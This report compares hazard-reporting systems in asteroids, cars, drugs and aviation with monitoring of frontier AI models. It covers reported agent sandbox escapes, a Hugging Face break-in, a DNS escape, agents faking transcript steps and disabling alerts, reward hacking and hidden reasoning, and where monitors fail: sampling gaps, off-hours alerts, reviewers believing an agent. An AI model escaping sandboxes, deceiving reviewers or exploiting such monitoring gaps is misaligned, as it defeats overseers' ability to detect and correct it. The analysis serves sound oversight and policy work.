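Still, the same loosely run programme had found about 95% of the objects at least a kilometre across, which are much easier to see. This suggests that a lack of resources was the main obstacle to finding the smaller ones. NASA has since signed agreements with four federal agencies, although in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the work, with help from a contractor. NASA's new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, is meant to finish the search, but NASA gave the project $90 million in 2023 instead of the $174 million it had expected to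 need. The telescope's planned launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, and its cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. It could take until about 2040 to find 90% of the smaller objects.

### General Motors' ignition switch

A 2000 law lets the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, require carmakers to send it data that might reveal a defect. Every quarter they submit counts of complaints and warranty claims, technical reports from the field, and all claims of death or injury. The agency also takes complaints directly from drivers.

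In some General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, for example when the driver's knee hit the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that from 2003 to 2013, GM sent the agency about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected models, and the agency received 9,266 complaints about them. Most of these probably concerned other faults, but some described the ignition switch fault exactly. In 2005 a driver wrote to the agency that the slightest touch to her switch would shut off the car.

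The agency's categories separated reports of the same fault. Carmakers had 24 codes to cover vehicles with over 15,000 components, and agency staff declined to advise them on which to use. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and a very similar account under "Electrical". The agency's own contractors filed a driver's complaint about the ignition switch under headlight switches.

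In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper concluded in a report on a fatal crash that the key had probably slipped and prevented the air bags from deploying. The trooper cited five similar complaints from the agency's own website. GM sent the report to the agency that June, and two employees there reviewed it, but neither made the connection. A separate report by the agency's crash investigators suggested the same link, but the defects office told auditors that its staff hadn't reviewed it.

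That November a panel considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to deploy in two GM models, which attributed four deaths and 11 injuries to the problem. The panel declined, partly because its members misunderstood when the air bags should deploy. One investigator had also calculated that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel wanted someone to keep monitoring the issue, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

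Part of the problem was workload. In 2014 one employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day and spent half his time on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He set aside roughly 90%. The agency ran statistical tests on carmakers' data but hadn't worked out what results to expect from cars without a defect, so it couldn't tell a real signal from chance. From 2012, GM sent most of its documents in a newer Word format that the agency's software couldn't read, and staff noticed this only after the recall.

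The agency's analysis was only partly to blame. The auditors didn't examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew, and GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect. Other companies also under-reported. One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and some wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". The agency had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it, relying instead on what one director called the "honor system".

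The trooper's report is the best evidence that poor analysis was a separate cause, since the trooper solved the problem using evidence from one crash and some public complaints. The trooper had a single case to explain, while the agency's screeners had tens of thousands of complaints a year. But the agency was also slow to give its staff the skills they lacked. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for investigators but had not carried it out.

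### Adverse drug reactions

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on spontaneous reports from people who notice a possible side effect and choose to report it. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported.

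Serious drug reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but not always. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for the more serious reactions.

The middle half of the estimates behind the 94% figure ran from 82% to 98%, though the figure is often quoted as if it were a constant. A regulator with 1,000 reports therefore couldn't tell whether there had been about 5,600 reactions (if 82% go unreported) or 50,000 (if 98% do). The studies also used very different methods, and the newest is more than 20 years old. Intensive searches can miss reactions too, which would make the true rate of under-reporting higher. But many unreported reactions are mild and familiar, and regulators may lose little by not hearing of them.

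The review also cannot show whether a legal duty helps. Canada provides a better test because its hospitals have had to report serious reactions since December 2019. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from one Quebec hospital, covering two years before the law and two years after. They found 302 serious events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them.

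This doesn't quite prove that the law had no effect. The hospital filed 76 reports in the two years after the law took effect, when it had about 32,000 stays. If those stays had the same rate of serious events as the sample, there were around 19,000 events and the hospital reported 0.4% of them. At that rate, the 162 events in the later half of the sample would include less than one reported case on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The researchers also counted any harmful event in a patient taking medicine unless there was proof of another cause, and some of these events were probably due to the patient's illness. Even so, the reporting rate was very likely well below the law's target of 100%.

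Drug companies file many reports when the law requires them to. Canadian reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 22,211 in 2010 to 96,559 in 2019, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, and over 90% came from organisations with a duty to report. But a company can report only the reactions it learns about, and it usually learns about them from the same busy clinicians.

A clinician who reports an adverse drug reaction gives up time, while the benefit goes mostly to future patients elsewhere. Incentives probably explain much of the under-reporting, but not all of it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite their earlier finding that under-reporting is strongly related to what health professionals know and believe. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse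 drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme. However, it also cites an Australian hospital that reported 72% of severe skin reactions, so very low rates aren't inevitable.

One response is to make reporting part of work that clinicians already have to do. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes ActionADE, a system in British Columbia that lets clinicians record a drug reaction for others caring for the patient and can automatically send serious cases to the regulator.

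Another response is active surveillance, in which researchers search medical records or insurance claims without waiting for a report. Its main advantage is that it also counts patients who took a drug and had no reaction. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the Food and Drug Administration received many reports of serious bleeding. The reports alone could not show whether bleeding was more common than with warfarin, an older drug, so the agency used insurance and medical records to compare new users of the two drugs. In 2012 it found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A larger study in 2014 found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines but less in the brain.

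Reports are still necessary despite active surveillance. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many warnings still begin with a clinician who finds something odd. Searching records works best when researchers already know which reaction to look for.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

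The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report such near misses. But the FAA also enforces the rules, and a pilot who describes a near miss is often describing a violation. In 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The programme is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form, stamped with the date, to the pilot. If the hazard looks urgent, they also warn the FAA or others. Some of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

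If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still open a case. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can show that the report went to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years. FAA rules separately forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

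Reporting to NASA doesn't alert the FAA to a violation, and the immunity gives pilots something in return for the effort. Doctors who report a drug reaction get nothing comparable. However, the effect of trust is hard to separate from the effects of NASA's involvement, the anonymity and the immunity, because all three help create it.

These incentives also affect which events pilots report. Immunity is most valuable when somebody else, such as a controller watching on radar, has seen the mistake, so pilots have less to gain from reporting mistakes nobody saw. NASA therefore warns that its report counts can't show how common a problem is. At most, they can show the minimum number of events, once analysts have allowed for several people reporting the same one.

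Suppose that 500 altitude errors happen each year and pilots report 20% of them, or 100. If an awareness campaign raises the reporting rate to 30%, the number of reports rises to 150 although flying is no more dangerous. If errors then fall to 400, there are 120 reports, still more than at the start. The counts are even less useful for measuring accident rates, because accidents are reported through a separate compulsory system and are not covered by the immunity. The reports can still show how a particular mistake happens, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know in 1974.

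### How far the comparisons apply to AI

| | Asteroids | Cars | Drugs | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard react to observation? | No | No | No | Crews may; aircraft don't | Models sometimes do |
| How long does old evidence stay useful? | Decades or longer | While the model is on the road | While the drug is in use | Often decades | Sometimes only months |
| Who holds the main evidence? | Anyone with a good telescope | Carmakers, drivers and police | Clinicians and patients | Crews, controllers and airlines | Mostly developers |
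| Can outsiders estimate what is missing? | Yes | Partly | Yes, from patient records | Not from the reports | Rarely |

The four causes all have counterparts in AI. A lack of resources is the most obvious, since the EU's AI Office has only a small team of safety specialists. But more money would help an AI regulator less than it would help NASA, because anyone can point a telescope at the sky, while the evidence of most AI incidents is in developers' private logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Searching the logs is also expensive. At more than $500,000 a day, a full year of OpenAI's review of its old records would cost over $180 million, compared with the $135.5 million NASA had for all its planetary defence work in 2023.

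An asteroid that astronomers miss this year will usually still be there next year, and once they know its orbit they can predict its path for decades. Finding 45% of the asteroids in 20 years is therefore slow but useful progress. By contrast, a test result for an AI model may be out of date within months, and a developer may delete the logs that would have revealed an incident.

The GM case is the closest parallel. OpenAI's responders in June 2026, like the agency's staff in 2007, had the crucial evidence but misread it. In both cases, the organisation's usual categories made the evidence harder to interpret. The cars also resemble AI models because every copy has the same defect, so properly understanding one incident can reveal a danger in thousands of other agents running on the same model.

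The parallel is weaker because developers replace their models much faster than drivers replace their cars. Many of the cars that drivers complained about in 2005 were still on the road in 2014, so the old complaints remained relevant. Some lessons from an older model do still apply to newer ones. When Anthropic recreated one of its break-ins, newer models still misbehaved, though less often than the original.

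The 94% under-reporting figure for drug reactions should not be applied to AI. A clinician has to suspect a reaction and then find time to write it up, while a developer can have software scan every transcript, which should make under-reporting easier to avoid. But the developer also has a stronger motive to stay silent, because it is reporting on its own product and may face a lawsuit, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect usually didn't make the drug.

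Aviation's immunity protects individual pilots who make an honest mistake, whereas the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Most of these laws also do little to separate the body that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, and the AI Office does both jobs. Even in California, where reports go to the disaster agency, a developer gets no immunity for filing one. Proposals to copy the aviation system for AI would have to decide whom to protect.

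Unlike asteroids and ignition switches, AI models can react to being observed, as the agents that faked steps in their transcripts did. Carmakers also adapted to a reporting system when they wrote "strange odor", but in the older fields only the people who report can mislead the authorities. An AI model can mislead its developer, so even an honest developer may pass on a false account.

Researchers could measure how many drug reactions went unreported because they had access to patients' records and could compare them with the reports. Few outsiders have that kind of access to an AI developer's logs, and those few need the developer's agreement. Until that changes, nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI.

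## Which monitoring designs find more, and how can one tell what they miss?

An AI developer could estimate roughly how much its monitors miss by comparing its incident reports with its logs, which outsiders can't do. This estimate would cover only the activity that someone checks, and in 2026 some of the worst incidents happened where no monitor was running.

### Coverage

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor, built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, for the coding agents its staff use. According to AINews, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions, each within 30 minutes of completion. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that it covered more than 99.9% of that traffic, with some custom and local set-ups left out.

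The figure applied only to coding agents. Four months later, the break-in at Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI was not running such monitors.

Coverage figures can mislead because they usually measure the share of activity monitored, while the danger is concentrated in a small part of it. Suppose cyber evaluations make up 1% of a developer's agent activity but produce half of its serious incidents. A monitor that reads everything else covers 99% of the activity but can find at most half of the serious incidents. Cyber evaluations should be among the first things to monitor, because the developer has switched off the usual filters and asked the model to hack.

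Anthropic had a similar gap. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the company reviewed part of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the break-ins during cyber evaluations fell in that part. Seven test runs were involved in the four break-ins. If the sampling was random, the chance of picking even one of the seven was

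1 − 0.998^7 ≈ 1.4%

Both companies seem to have watched their tests less closely because they trusted the sandbox. OpenAI now says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Gaps like these are hard to notice because a monitor that isn't running raises no alarms, just like one with nothing to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large one. It also reports that a few contractors obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after their access route had been open for several weeks. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. In another case, a bug left calls to subagents (helper agents that an agent starts) unreviewed until an outside tester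 found it in March.

Agents can also create gaps in monitoring. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it interpreted the instruction as covering the monitoring system's notifications.

To find gaps in its monitoring, a developer needs a complete list of the places where its models run. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, could supply much of that list. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job must get an identification number from Control Room. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job is still authorised. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI could compare the list of jobs with the jobs it monitors to find any that are unmonitored. The company also continually checks for models running outside the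 system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's service for customers has separate shutdown tools.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that spends little computing power on most activity and much more on anything suspicious. It has four layers:

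1. Screening. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces text. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
2. Model review. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. Investigation. An AI agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code in an isolated environment. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
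4. Outside evidence. For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Some independent evidence supports using probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and used it to build probes that work in real time. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result. OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI. It therefore also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of what the probes do not flag.

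Some work goes straight to the AI reviewer without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that this includes staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and frontier reinforcement learning, in which the most advanced models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A single turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

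For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model has tools. This rule would have covered the July evaluations if it had existed then and had applied to the models involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

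Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the system finds. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on its Terra or Luna models. It acknowledged that this was partly because it had written the monitors' instructions with Sol in mind, and it gave no detection rates. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion.

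### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to stop them.

The replay shows that the system can now catch this incident, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks because OpenAI had spent three months studying this one while it rebuilt its monitors. The agents in a replay also can't adapt to the new monitors. The test ended with the alert, so it didn't cover how staff would respond. In June, the on-call staff received an alert and advised that the run could continue.

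The September escape that the monitors caught within 15 minutes was real. During a training run, a model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the run was still under way when a person began reviewing the alert. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models and resumed it on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

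This is better evidence than the replay because nobody had prepared the monitors for that escape. But it is a single case, and we know about it because the monitors caught it. If they had missed another escape that month, it wouldn't appear in OpenAI's account. The case also occurred during training, and frontier training is the only work for which OpenAI's system can wake someone at any hour.

### The false-alarm problem

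Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 million transcripts contain 10 real incidents, and a monitor finds 90% of the incidents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts. It would raise 9 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take almost 1,700 hours.

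A second review can remove most of the false alarms, but it also removes some real cases. Suppose each further review keeps 90% of the real incidents it sees and wrongly keeps 1% of the false alarms:

| | Real incidents left | False alarms left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After screening | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| After a second review | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 81% |
| After a third review | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 73% |

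The second review reduces human work from 1,700 hours to 18 but loses about one more real incident. For most developers that would be worthwhile. The third review loses almost another and saves only about 17 hours, so it would be better to have people check the 108 alerts.

Later reviews can't recover an incident that screening missed, so it makes sense to set the first layer to catch more, as OpenAI does. If screening now finds 99% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it passes on about 100,000 false alarms. After two more reviews, 8 real incidents and 10 false alarms remain, up from 7.3 and 1. People still have only 18 alerts to check, but the second layer has to process ten times as many transcripts.

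These figures assume that the reviews make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless transcript that confuses one reviewer will often confuse the next. For example, many false alarms might come from authorised hacking exercises, which look like attacks. If the second review wrongly kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 2,000 would remain.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which an AI auditor caught about 98% of the cheating in agents' logs. The auditor also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of its flags were correct. Cheating is common, and at the same error rates, a much smaller share of flags would be correct for something as rare as a break-in.

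Diario TI reports that OpenAI gets so many false alarms that it limits alerts outside frontier training to working hours and, for internal Codex use, has turned off the alerts that call people. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the warning time in the Hugging Face replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which avoids the wait. For the rest, fewer false alarms would shorten the delay more than faster detection would.

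### Estimating what the monitors missed

Counting alerts can't show how many incidents a monitor missed. A developer can estimate that number in three ways, each of which depends on a different assumption.

#### Checking a random sample

The developer can check a random sample of the transcripts that its monitors did not flag. If a 5% sample contains two real incidents, the unflagged transcripts probably contain about

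2 / 0.05 = 40

If the monitors had correctly flagged 60 others, their recall would be about 60%. But an estimate based on two cases is imprecise. At 95% confidence, the monitors could have missed anywhere from about 5 to 145 cases, which would put recall between 29% and 92%.

OpenAI's random 5% sample gives it the data to make this calculation for its probes. But an AI reviewer judges the sample first, so problems that neither the probes nor the reviewer can recognise would not be counted. To find such problems, a developer would need people, or a very different reviewer, to examine at least part of the sample.

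Random checks can easily miss very rare incidents, and would probably have missed Claude's break-ins. The monitor in the earlier example missed one incident in 10 million transcripts, and a 5% sample would have a 5% chance of including it. To improve its chances, the developer could sample a larger share of the riskiest activity, such as cyber evaluations, and then adjust its estimate for the uneven sampling.

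#### Comparing two reviews

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do something similar with two independent reviews of the same records. Suppose the first finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second review found half of the first review's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases. Its 15 cases then suggest a total of

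20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The reviews found 25 different incidents between them, so about five remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if both reviews share a blind spot. Suppose there are another 10 incidents that neither review could recognise. The true total is then 40, but the reviews still find 20 and 15 incidents, with 10 in common, so the estimate remains 30. Even without a complete blind spot, both reviews tend to find the incidents that are easier to detect, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the reviews specialise in different kinds of incident, because they then overlap too little.

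In March, OpenAI reported a comparison of this kind, in which its monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with other cases. The formula would give the monitor a recall of 100%, but that figure is little evidence of how well it catches an agent that hides its actions. Employees mostly report what they can see, such as an agent that deletes the wrong file, and a monitor should find those cases easily too.

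A better second detector would use different evidence from the first. In January OpenAI described a method that looks for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, even when the users don't realise what went wrong. The method doesn't need a list of known failures, so it could find problems that a monitor's instructions leave out. It wouldn't have helped with the July attack, because there was no user to react.

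#### Planting test cases

The developer can also insert known incidents into the records and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch 45 of 50, recall for that kind of incident is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It also uses adversarial audits to check whether its safeguards would detect new kinds of failure.

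A test with planted incidents measures recall only for the kinds of incident that the developer planted. If half of real incidents resemble the planted ones, and the monitors catch 90% of those but only 20% of the rest, their true recall is 55%. OpenTools reports on a study in which AI auditors caught 71% to 81% of deliberate underperformance by agents, but all of those cases were artificial, and real ones might be less obvious.

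Planted cases can at least test the whole process, from detection to response. If the developer plants one on a Friday evening without warning the staff, it will learn whether the monitor raises an alert and whether anyone reads it, understands it and stops the run. Planting one in every type of workload would also test coverage, since a case that produces no alert may have been planted where no monitor was running.

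### Anthropic's second scan

In August, Anthropic found its fourth break-in, which its first review had not identified. That review may have overlooked the incident or may never have been meant to cover it.

The review was meant to cover the January break-in. Anthropic aimed to scan transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the 141,006 transcripts in similar terms. The break-in happened in a cyber evaluation by the same contractor, on a machine with internet access, so its transcript should have been among them. But Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts. The agents missed a whole set, so the company never scanned it.

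The first review missed the January break-in because the 141,006 transcripts it covered did not include it. A more capable reviewer reading the same transcripts would have missed it too. A complete list of the contractor's tests would have been more useful.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. The wider search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, for Claude to review.

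The wider scan found no new incidents of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring about the kind of incident it looked for. But because the filter selected for signs of internet access, the scan would probably have missed an agent that damaged Anthropic's internal systems without going online.

The four known incidents also served as a small test of the scan's recall, and the scan found all four. But a method that finds only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Staff also knew about these incidents when they designed the scan, so they may have chosen signs that fitted them.

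Comparing the two reviews is equally reassuring. The second found four incidents, including all three that the first had found, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. This is weak evidence because the reviews weren't independent. Anthropic ran both and relied on AI for both, and the second followed from the first. To learn more, the company could have people or another developer's model read a random sample of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, and a smaller sample of the other 472 million.

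### When a reviewer believes the agent

AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. One researcher told Axios that people can't realistically monitor agents without using more AI (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Even METR, which had only about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the Hugging Face attack, relied on AI agents to read them. Hall and Thompson report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) that this cost METR roughly $400,000, or at most about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 10,000 alerts in the same depth could cost up to $3 million.

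An AI reviewer usually reads the agent's reasoning, which helps when the agent writes that it plans to cheat but can mislead the reviewer when the agent has convinced itself of something false. For this reason, Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

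Anthropic's experiments suggest a partial remedy. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the earlier conversation, were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. A reviewer that sees only the agent's actions and their results might flag behaviour that a reviewer with the full transcript would accept. It would also raise more false alarms, because it couldn't tell an authorised test from an attack. A developer could use both kinds of reviewer and look closely at cases where they disagree.

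Another safeguard is to check facts that don't depend on what the agent believes. A network log shows whether a machine connected to the internet, whatever the agent wrote about a simulation. OpenAI's fourth layer uses such records, but only on cases that earlier layers have sent to it. If the AI reviewer has already accepted the agent's explanation, it may never be checked against the logs. It would be safer for a forbidden connection to trigger an investigation by itself. Anthropic has built a similar safeguard, a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to escape its test environment.

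Developers also have to choose which model to use as the reviewer. Anthropic's routine monitors run on weaker models than the ones they watch, Diario TI reports, and in March an outside tester found that very basic manipulation could fool the monitors. A stronger reviewer should catch more, but it costs more and may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both are copies of the same model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore treats a monitor's capability and its trustworthiness as separate claims that a developer should have to support.

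Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors could less easily detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Training can make the problem worse, because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. OpenAI has observed this, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example. Anthropic tries to avoid the same problem, but it discovered this year that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their reasoning.

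This makes a drop in alerts hard to interpret. If a new model triggers half as many as its predecessor, it may behave better or be better at hiding bad behaviour. Rerunning the same planted cases with each new model could help tell which. If the monitors still catch 90% of them, better behaviour becomes the more likely explanation.

### Activity that the developer cannot read

Monitoring is weaker once customers are using a model. OpenAI announced that it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. But according to Diario TI's account of the October description, the system covers tool use through OpenAI's Responses programming interface and not through another of its interfaces, Chat Completions.

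OpenAI's external system also doesn't routinely send suspicious cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. This protects customers' privacy, but it may leave the developer unaware of an incident that its own software has flagged. The reporting laws depend on what the developer knows, so an alert seen only by a customer probably wouldn't start a deadline.

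Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data, which can limit the context available to its monitors. An automated monitor can still check each request as it arrives, but an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests may be recognisable only when they are seen together. Deletion also rules out a later search like Anthropic's. The developer could keep a short record of each alert without the conversation, but this would only let it count suspicious cases, not find out what the monitor had got wrong.

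A developer has even less information when someone else runs the tests. Anthropic's total of four break-ins doesn't include the incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately.

When people download a model's weights and run it on their own machines, its developer receives no transcripts. Detection then depends on whoever runs the model and on the websites and organisations it contacts. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports about agents on the public internet, shows how little outsiders can sometimes establish. Volunteers found what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives, but could not identify the model or its operator. In another case, they identified the models, including versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok, that had tried to get past websites' checks for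 automated visitors during public benchmark runs. They found no proof that any had succeeded.

People remain an important source of reports even where automatic monitoring is extensive. In generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure can't be applied directly to agents that exceed their limits, because cloud incidents include outages and other ordinary faults, while an agent may exceed its limits without disturbing any user. But it suggests that a developer relying on monitors alone would miss a lot.

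## Which reporting and access rules would bring more to light?

Around 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. No law clearly required the company to tell anyone, and within seven weeks its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A wider duty to report might have alerted an authority to the May events. It would not have revealed the Medicare break-in before August, because nobody at OpenAI knew of it. Finding unnoticed incidents requires better monitoring or outsiders with access to the developer's records.

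### Learning or accountability?

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of its rules. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. Some help people learn from mistakes and others hold companies responsible for harm, but few do both, because a company is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it.

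An authority that wanted to learn as much as possible would accept reports of near misses, keep reporters' names confidential and share the lessons widely. To hold companies accountable, it would make reports compulsory and follow them up with inspections or fines. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

AI developers may well stay silent about incidents, since they have seen California use OpenAI's own disclosures against it in a lawsuit. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. A developer that hides the incident and is found out pays the same $50 million plus a fine. With a 5% chance of discovery, hiding is cheaper on average than reporting if the fine is below $950 million. Raising the chance to 50% lowers that threshold to $50 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

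Legal protection for companies that report could make up much of the difference in cost between reporting an incident and hiding it. If protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding at a 50% chance of discovery, even without a fine. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to reach $50 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. Protection therefore works best alongside outside access, which makes it more likely that someone will discover a hidden incident.

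If reporting gave developers immunity, a careless developer could report first to escape the consequences. A narrower rule could bar the authority from using a near-miss report as evidence, but still let it act on evidence from other sources and let victims sue. Aviation's immunity is also limited, as it excludes crimes and accidents.

### Near misses and escapes

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation exposes that flaw to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that caused it. The Hugging Face attack roughly followed this path. The hazard was that OpenAI's software store let isolated agents communicate, and the situation arose when agents were run with access to the store. The forbidden internet access in May was close to a near miss, and the July break-in was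 a harm event.

Existing laws apply mostly to the last stage. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) described the problem for American lawmakers as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

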